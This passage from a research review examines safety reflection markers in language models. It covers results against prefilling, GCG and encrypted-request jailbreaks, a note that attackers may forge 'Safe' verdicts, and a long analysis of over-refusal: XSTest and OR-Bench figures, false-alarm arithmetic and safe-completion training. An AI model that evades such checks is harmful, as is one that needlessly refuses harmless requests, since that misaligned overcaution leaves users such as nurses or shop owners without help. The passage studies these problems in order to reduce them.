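The most direct comparison of two forms comes from Li and colleagues, who added a hint of up to about 15 words after each verdict. To produce the training data, a 20-billion-parameter model read two neighbouring segments and wrote a short instruction leading from the first to the second. The hint therefore describes what comes next without explaining why anything is harmful.

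| Measure | Verdict only | Verdict and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, prefilling | 7.47% | 0.30% |
| Harmful compliance, GCG on DirectHarm4 | 2.89% | 0.88% |
| Harmful compliance, GCG on AdvBench | 1.56% | 1.10% |
| Successful attacks before instruction training | 2.92% | 1.01% |
| Helpful replies to Alpaca instructions | 96.00% | 92.67% |
| Attack success after fine-tuning on mathematics, without the provider's protections | 20.75% | 33.50% |

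The improvement under prefilling is large, with a rate of 0.30%, or one reply in 330. Scores on general knowledge and instruction following stayed about the same or rose slightly. The model replied helpfully to ten fewer of the 300 instructions, which leaves it about level with the model trained without any verdicts (93.67%).

Hints didn't make the habit last through fine-tuning on mathematics. A longer marker gives the model more to practise during training, but it is apparently no harder to forget.

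It is also unclear why hints helped. Writing a plan may commit the model to a direction before it writes the next passage. Some of the improvement may also come from learning from a stronger teacher, since the hints came from a model more than 30 times larger than the 0.6-billion-parameter guard model that produced the verdicts. Testing neutral hints of the same length, or hints written by the small model, would help separate these causes. Hints also add a lot of text for a routine check, since 15 words after every segment of up to 100 words lengthen an answer by about 15% or more.

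In Zhang and colleagues' study of large reasoning models, short safety reasoning worked about as well as long reasoning. That reasoning came before the answer, though, and a check in the middle of a reply might benefit from more detail.

### How the question is worded

The exact words can matter a lot when the marker is a phrase that prompts the model to judge. Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*. They collected French sentences that GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.2-3B had all translated into English, 445 offensive and 482 harmless. They then used seven different prompts to ask each model to reflect on the translation and block it if it was unsafe.

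With the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini blocked 75.8% of the offensive translations and kept 97.8% of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 86.8%. With the worst prompt, its accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 52% for blocking nothing. The best prompt for one model could be the worst for another. Even with their best prompts, the other two models, Gemini and Llama, reached only 68.2% and 56.9%.

The researchers also tried a prompt without self-reflection, which told the model to watch for unsafe content only in the French sentence. GPT-4o-mini caught offensive sentences as well with this prompt as with reflection, but it kept only 82.9% of the harmless ones. That is about 82 false alarms, compared with 11 with reflection.

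That comparison changes more than the wording, because with reflection the model saw both the French sentence and its English translation. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to this extra information. Gemini did better without reflection. The three models are also small and old by current standards, so the experiment is better evidence that wording can matter than of which words to use now.

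Tests on medical exam questions show how a prompt can push a model towards finding fault. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 62.1% before reflection. It rose to 63.7% when the researchers asked the model to reflect critically on its answer, but fell to 52.5% when they asked it to verify whether the answer was wrong. Asking Gemini to reflect critically reduced its accuracy from 55.6% to 43.4%. On school mathematics, prompts that made the models change more wrong answers also tended to make them change more right ones. Many of these prompts mostly changed how willing the models were to revise their answers.

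The wording of some safety markers suggests a harmful verdict. CARE's apology is one example. The instruction for REFLECTOR's teacher was also leading, because it described every partial answer as incorrect. Phan and colleagues' question is more neutral because it includes both possible verdicts. No experiment has compared leading and neutral wordings at the same point in the same replies, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

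### "Wait" and "hmm"

Work on ordinary reasoning tasks suggests that phrases such as "wait" are unreliable signs of a real check. Reasoning models often write these phrases even without safety training, so a safety method could use them as ready-made markers. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, discouraged about 35 such words in two DeepSeek-distilled models, either by telling the model to avoid them or by blocking them during decoding. As a control, they blocked random words.

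These are the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracies on the first attempt. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro test general reasoning and knowledge, while AIME and GSM8K test mathematics.

| Test | No change | Told to avoid the words | Words blocked | Random words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7% | 61.6% | 66.0% | 61.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 38.7% | 32.7% | 41.5% | 39.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 21.6% | 23.3% | 23.4% | 20.1% |
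| GSM8K | 91.2% | 87.7% | 89.5% | 88.8% |

Blocking the words improved three of the four scores. The smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model did slightly better on the two general tests but worse in mathematics, where its AIME accuracy fell from 15.1% to 10.1%. Some of the improvements may come from the 4,096-token limit on each reply, since a solution with fewer detours is more likely to fit. The list of blocked words also included very common ones, such as "I", "we" and "let", so the experiment changed the model's whole style as well as its markers.

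Yu and colleagues illustrate how repeated markers may lead a model away from a correct intermediate answer, but they do not measure how often this happens. The equivalent in a safety check would be a model that writes a harmless answer, repeatedly generates markers to check it for problems and eventually refuses.

Reflection often continued when the researchers blocked the words. In one reply, the model wrote that there must be a mistake in its understanding, reread the problem and corrected its answer from 170 to 350. On GSM8K, almost all of the 7-billion-parameter model's reflective replies stayed reflective. This makes Ma and colleagues' interpretation of the blocked reflect token plausible, but it doesn't show that their model did the same.

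Telling a model to avoid the words had less predictable effects. It sometimes made "wait" more frequent, and on GSM8K it removed much of the larger model's reflection. A provider that wants fewer interruptions therefore can't assume that an instruction will reduce the number of markers, or that fewer markers mean fewer checks.

Selective blocking may work better. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) targets reflections that only confirm what the model has already written. Their opening words tend to have lower probabilities than those of other reflections, so the method blocks "wait" only when its probability is below a threshold. Thresholds of 0.3 or less removed many redundant reflections and left most others alone, which shortened the output without making the answers worse. Blocking "wait" is still imprecise because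 the word often follows "But", and blocking either word affects reflections that start with the other. A rare but necessary safety check could also begin with a low-probability "wait", so the threshold would need testing on harmful text.

### Comparing the four forms

The studies of the reset token, the red flag token, REFLECTOR and Safety Reflection Pretraining didn't train the same model on the same examples with each of the four forms, so their results can't show whether a special token is safer than a phrase or whether an explanation is worth its length. Huang and colleagues' safety result has the same limitation, because they compared a model trained with their Self-Reflection token with a baseline and not with a model trained on another form of marker. The hint experiment comes closest to a controlled comparison, but it adds a plan and a stronger teacher as well as extra words.

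| Form | Typical length | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new special token | One token, or none if software only reads its probability | The reset token and red flag token resisted most prefilling attacks | Has no meaning before training |
| Special token and explanation | About 40 words in a REFLECTOR example | Strong defence against indirect attacks, but blocking the reflect token changed little | The model may ignore its own explanation |
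| Fixed verdict | A few tokens per check | Li and colleagues' verdicts greatly reduced successful attacks; a hint reduced them further | An attacker may forge a "Safe" verdict |
| Ordinary phrase | One word to a sentence | Can work without training, but Liu and colleagues found large effects of wording | Hard to count or adjust, and may suggest that something is wrong |

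## What do unnecessary interruptions cost?

A false alarm can delay an answer by a fraction of a second or deprive the user of the whole answer, so the false-alarm rate alone doesn't measure the burden on users. That burden depends mostly on what the system does after the marker.

### From a short delay to a lost answer

The mildest effects of unnecessary interruptions are extra tokens and delay. REFLECTOR made replies to school mathematics problems about 4% longer. In Progressive Self-Reflection, choosing the number of checks for each reply cut the Llama test's running time by about a sixth compared with one fixed check. Scheduled checks add tokens and delay to every long reply, whether or not they raise an alarm.

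A false alarm can also discard good text. Suppose the system checks a harmless 512-token reply every 32 tokens, and one of the 16 checks, chosen at random, raises a false alarm. Starting the reply again discards 272 tokens on average, while returning to the previous checkpoint discards 32.

An interruption can damage what follows even when the good text is kept. An apology in the middle of ordinary advice is confusing, and a groundless warning can disrupt an argument. In Theron's experiment, inserting a low confidence rating after a correct step led to wrong answers in many cases where the answer would have been right.

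The greatest harm usually comes from refusing a harmless request. Suppose a check wrongly flags the answer to the shop owner who asked about blind spots. The harm depends on what the flag triggers. If it only starts a second, more careful check out of sight, the owner waits a moment and gets the answer. If it triggers a fixed refusal, the owner gets nothing and may not know how to rephrase the question.

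### How small error rates add up

If each check wrongly flags harmless text with probability f, and the errors are independent, the share of harmless replies with at least one false alarm after n checks is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a detector wrongly fires on 0.5% of checks of harmless text (f = 0.5%) and checks each reply 16 times, it interrupts 1 − 0.995¹⁶, or about 7.7%, of harmless replies, which is about one in 13. To keep that share at 1%, the error rate per check would have to be about 0.06%, or one in 1,600.

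Harmful requests are also rare in ordinary use. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful and the system catches 90 of them. It also interrupts about 763 of the 9,900 harmless replies, so only 90 of 853 alarms (10.6%) are correct. If only 10 replies were harmful, about 1% of the alarms would be correct.

A second check before any refusal could prevent most unnecessary refusals. If it confirmed 5% of the false alarms and 90% of the catches, 38 harmless replies would end in refusal instead of 763, and the system would still stop 81 harmful ones. This assumes that the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes.

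False alarms are probably not independent across checks, because the checks cover overlapping text about the same subject. If they always occurred together, so that a harmless reply triggered either all 16 checks or none, only 0.5% of harmless replies would be interrupted. A more realistic case lies between these two extremes. Suppose that 5% of harmless replies concern sensitive subjects and have a 10% false-alarm rate per check, while the rest never raise an alarm. The average rate per check is still 0.5%, but about 4% of all harmless replies are interrupted, including 81% of the sensitive ones.

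The overall false alarm rate is lower than 7.7%, but nearly all of the false alarms affect people such as shop owners, nurses and crime writers. Trying again also helps them less. If errors were independent, a second attempt would raise another false alarm only 7.7% of the time, but in this example it would do so 81% of the time for a sensitive subject.

The same problem affects the detection of harmful replies. A disguise that gets past the first check may get past all of them, as CodeChameleon's encrypted requests often did against Progressive Self-Reflection. If errors were independent, a detector that flagged harm in only 13.4% of checks would catch 90% of harmful replies after 16 checks.

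### When an interruption is worth it

Whether 763 false alarms are too many for 90 catches depends on what each is worth. Let p be the probability that the text is harmful, C the cost of a needless interruption, L the loss from a missed harm and e the chance that reflection averts the harm. If a justified interruption has no cost of its own, the expected losses are:

Interrupt: (1 − p)C + p(1 − e)L

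Continue: pL

Interrupting gives the lower loss when (1 − p)C is less than peL, which means:

p > C / (C + eL)

The units do not matter, only the ratio between the costs. Here are two invented cases:

| Case | C | L | e | Interrupt when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short hidden check, serious harm | 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Refusal, offensive remark | 20 | 50 | 0.8 | 33.3% |

Across the 10,000 replies, false alarms from the hidden check do 763 units of harm, while the check prevents 90 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 45,000 units. False alarms from the refusal do 15,260 units of harm, and the refusal prevents only 3,600. The same detector is therefore well worth using with the hidden check but does more harm than good with the refusal. If the refusal guarded against the serious harm, its threshold would be 2.4%.

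Sel and colleagues' rewards for backtracking give a threshold of about 43%, which fits this formula. That threshold is high for a dangerous instruction, though it may suit a minor lapse in tone.

The value of e falls when attackers can reword a refused request and try again, or when the model's own reasoning tends to lead it to help.

In the formula, p must match how often such text is really harmful. Suppose a detector gives a score of 70%, which would be accurate if half of all text were harmful. If only 1% is harmful, the odds become (0.70 / 0.30) × (0.01 / 0.99) = 0.024, a probability of about 2.3%. That justifies the hidden check but not the refusal for an offensive remark. Such adjustments are harder when the detector writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because of the overconfidence that Chegini and colleagues found.

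### How researchers measure over-refusal

Much of the evidence about false refusals comes from *XSTest*, which uses harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to make one's wife explode with laughter. The questions cover ten kinds of resemblance, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, video games and historical events. In the first tests, on models from 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) fully refused 38% of the questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. The researchers concluded that the models reacted too strongly to particular words.

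Current models do much better on *XSTest* than earlier ones did. Stanford's AIMS Lab, which has results for 81 models, marks the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models well. A small change in the score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles harder requests. *OR-Bench* is a larger alternative. According to the lab's page, the full collection has about 80,000 prompts, including harmless but sensitive requests and a separate set of toxic ones.

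The number of refusals also depends on how they are counted. In XSTest, people read each reply, and an answer that only suggests alternatives counts as a full refusal. Many later studies search for stock phrases instead. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared such a search with an independent judge on 160 replies. The search found 46 of the 80 replies that the judge considered refusals and wrongly flagged one other reply. It missed refusals that lacked a phrase such as "I cannot". Some of the replies came from models that the researchers had pushed into repetitive nonsense, so the search may do better on normal text. But a method that only made refusals more polite could still appear to reduce them if a study counted them by phrase search.

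Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. One of them, based on OR-Bench, tests models on harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm. Its score is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on the refusal rate, so a model that refuses everything cannot get the top score.

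The weighting still affects which markers look worthwhile. If the score were a weighted average with, for example, two thirds of the weight on refusals, a marker could raise correct refusals by 2 points and lower answers to harmless requests by 4 points without changing the score. Artificial Analysis also limits the index to harms that nearly everyone condemns. This makes the scores easier to agree on, but it leaves out the borderline requests that depend on judgement, where false alarms are most likely. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without separate safety classifiers, so a guard-based method such as CARE would not affect their scores.

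### When reflection reduced false refusals

Reflection can make models refuse fewer harmless requests. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked five safety-trained chat models to reason about a request before answering. The models then answered 6 to 16 percentage points more of XSTest's harmless questions. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma model went from answering 52% to 68%, and Llama-2-7B from 84% to 94%. Compliance with the harmful counterparts stayed at 2% or less.

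The researchers then fine-tuned 15 pretrained models on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests. In one version, the models learned to refuse the harmful requests directly, and in the other they learned to write a reflection on the request before refusing. The replies to ordinary instructions contained no reflection, so the models learned to reflect only when safety was at issue.

After training on reflections written by GPT-4, Llama-2-70B answered 96% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 64% after training on direct refusals. Both versions complied with 1% of the requests in a separate harmful set, and their scores in mathematics and general knowledge were almost the same. Training models on their own reflections reduced false refusals less than training them on GPT-4's. For Gemma-2-9B, it also raised compliance with the harmful set from 7% to 10%, while GPT-4's reflections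 lowered it to 3%.

The improvement is more striking because every reflection in the training data ended in a refusal. Si and colleagues found that the trained models relied less on individual alarming words. A model trained only to refuse may associate the word "kill" with refusal. Having to explain the danger may prevent this, because there is little danger to explain in killing a Python process. In *Refuse without Refusal*, training on explanations of harm also reduced needless refusals.

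These results count against the claim that reflection can only make a model more cautious. But the model reflected on the request before answering, so the results do not directly support interrupting it mid-reply. The largest gain also came from a model that had refused more than a third of the harmless questions and so had more room to improve. When Ri and colleagues tested newer reasoning models on harder requests, the inserted reflections that reduced attack success also increased false refusals.

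### Adjusting refusals after training

If a model is trained to write a special refusal token before it refuses, a provider can reduce false refusals without retraining it. A developer can train a separate token for each category of refusal, such as violence or self-harm. The provider can then lower the score of one token, as with the reset token, or allow it only when its probability passes a threshold. For example, a security company could reduce refusals about illegal activity and leave those about self-harm unchanged.

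Changing a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, because it does not make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) try to reduce both kinds of error by acting on the model's internal activations instead of the token's probability. They started with a Llama 3 8B model that already wrote refusal tokens for different categories, and extracted a direction in its activations for each category. A small probe classifies each request to determine whether to push the model towards refusal or away from it. They report fewer refusals of harmless requests and more refusals of harmful ones across their benchmarks.

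The probe may explain much of the result, since it assesses each request separately. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that they had different internal directions, but pushing the model along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusals and over-refusals. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Controls for each category may therefore be less independent than they appear, at least when a provider changes the model's activations rather than the tokens' scores.

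### Skipping checks that rarely find anything

Stopping checks that are unlikely to help also saves time. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied how reasoning models check their work in mathematics. Reflective steps often made up a third or more of the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, roughly half of these steps rechecked an earlier result, and 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed it.

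Their method suppresses some of these rechecks while the model is running:

1. A small classifier detects a sentence that begins a recheck.
2. The program searches a store of 10,000 past rechecks for the 30 most similar cases.
3. If more than 80% of those cases found no error, it inserts a sentence stating that the result needs no further checking.
4. The model moves on to the next step.

The abstract's maximum token saving of 20.3%, described as leaving accuracy unchanged, came from a simpler version that suppressed every recheck. On the MATH-500 test, that version lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 95.8% to 95.2%. The selective method saved 16.8% of tokens on the same test and raised accuracy to 97.2%. Across five tests, it shortened the reasoning of three models by an average of about 8–9%. Average accuracy rose by about half a point for two of them and fell by 0.9 points for the third.

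When the inserted sentence was only "No need to check", the model sometimes wrote "but let me check" and began again, which could produce a loop. Stating that the result was correct and then telling the model to proceed worked better. The researchers also switched off detection for three steps after each suppression.

Long and colleagues did not test safety checks, and their 80% rule would be risky where an error could cause serious harm. The rule skips a check that may have almost a 20% chance of finding an error, while in the first worked example above even a 0.2% chance of harm justified a short check. Thirty past cases are also far too few to establish that a risk is below 0.2%. The method suits a low-stakes problem, such as a repeated sum, better than a rare and dangerous one.

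### A limited answer instead of a refusal

A system can also make its final action less disruptive. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge whether its output would be safe instead of deciding only whether to accept the request. The model learns to answer harmless requests fully, give general guidance when only the details are dangerous, and refuse with an explanation and alternatives when even a partial answer would be unsafe.

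The researchers illustrate the problem with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The older o3 model answered the request that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. When given the engineering version, GPT-5 withheld the figures but suggested relevant safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

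During reinforcement learning, one score measures helpfulness, h, and another measures safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Useful alternatives count towards helpfulness even when the model declines the original task. With invented scores, possible replies to the shop owner would earn:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
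| Refusal that suggests a security adviser | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| General advice on blind spots and cameras | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Detailed plan for stealing unseen | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Unlike REFLECTOR's reward, this one discourages needless refusal. OpenAI's revised policy includes a similar case, in which the model may give a broad overview of the methods car thieves use but no detailed instructions.

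Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise matched models, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each prompt. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. The researchers also report that it was substantially more helpful, but they averaged helpfulness only over safe replies, so the comparison leaves out replies that were helpful but unsafe.

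A limited answer can still leave users without what they need. A licensed fireworks technician may need the figures that GPT-5 withheld, and XSTest would count a reply containing only alternatives as a full refusal. For many users, though, a limited answer is better than none. If it reduced the harm of a false alarm from 20 to 5 in the offensive-remark example, the threshold for interrupting would fall from 33% to 11%. The share of alarms that were correct, 10.6%, would then be just below the threshold.

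Safe completions don't need a reflection marker, but a system with one could give a similarly limited answer after an alarm. *ALTSTEER* (2026) more cautiously keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. False refusals are then less frustrating, but they happen just as often.

### What each method measured on harmless requests

The studies of reflection markers measured different side effects, and some measured only one or two. The table gives the main results for harmless requests and ordinary tasks, and any reported delays.

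| Method | Costs measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reset token | Delay, needless resets, helpfulness | About one second on safety prompts; almost no resets on harmless requests; helpfulness rose for Llama and fell for Gemma |
| Red flag token | General knowledge, 159 harmless prompts | Similar to the original models |
| Reasoning-to-Defend | Answers on XSTest | Slightly more full answers for Qwen2.5-14B |
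| Safety Reflection Pretraining | Helpfulness on 300 everyday instructions | 96.0%, compared with 93.7% without verdicts |
| REFLECTOR | Reply length, accuracy | Mathematics replies 4% longer and more accurate |
| Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback | Knowledge, reasoning and mathematics | Within 0.3 points of the original models |
| Self-ReSET | Answers on XSTest | More for one model, slightly fewer for another |
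| Progressive Self-Reflection | Running time, accuracy, chat summaries | More checks took longer; scores hardly changed |
| SafePath's inserted phrase | Mathematics and science | Average accuracy changed by less than 3 points |
| SafeRemind | Refusals on XSTest, mathematics | Refusals rose from 4.4% to 19.2%; accuracy fell by 2.2 points |
| CARE | Waiting, reply quality | About 57 tokens of waiting; quality slightly below an unguided retry |
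| Single-neuron method | Mathematics, harmless requests that look harmful | All three models answered fewer of those requests |
| Think Before Refusal | Answers on XSTest and OR-Bench, general ability | Fewer false refusals, with similar general ability |

The accuracy scores in the table are weak evidence about refusals, because SafePath's phrase hardly changed those scores but raised over-refusal in Ri and colleagues' re-test.

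A system that raises no false alarms on a small test may still raise many in everyday use. If it raises none on 250 harmless requests, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, using the usual 95% confidence limit of roughly 3/n for zero errors in n trials. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless requests without a false alarm, and those requests would have to resemble the ones the provider's users actually make.
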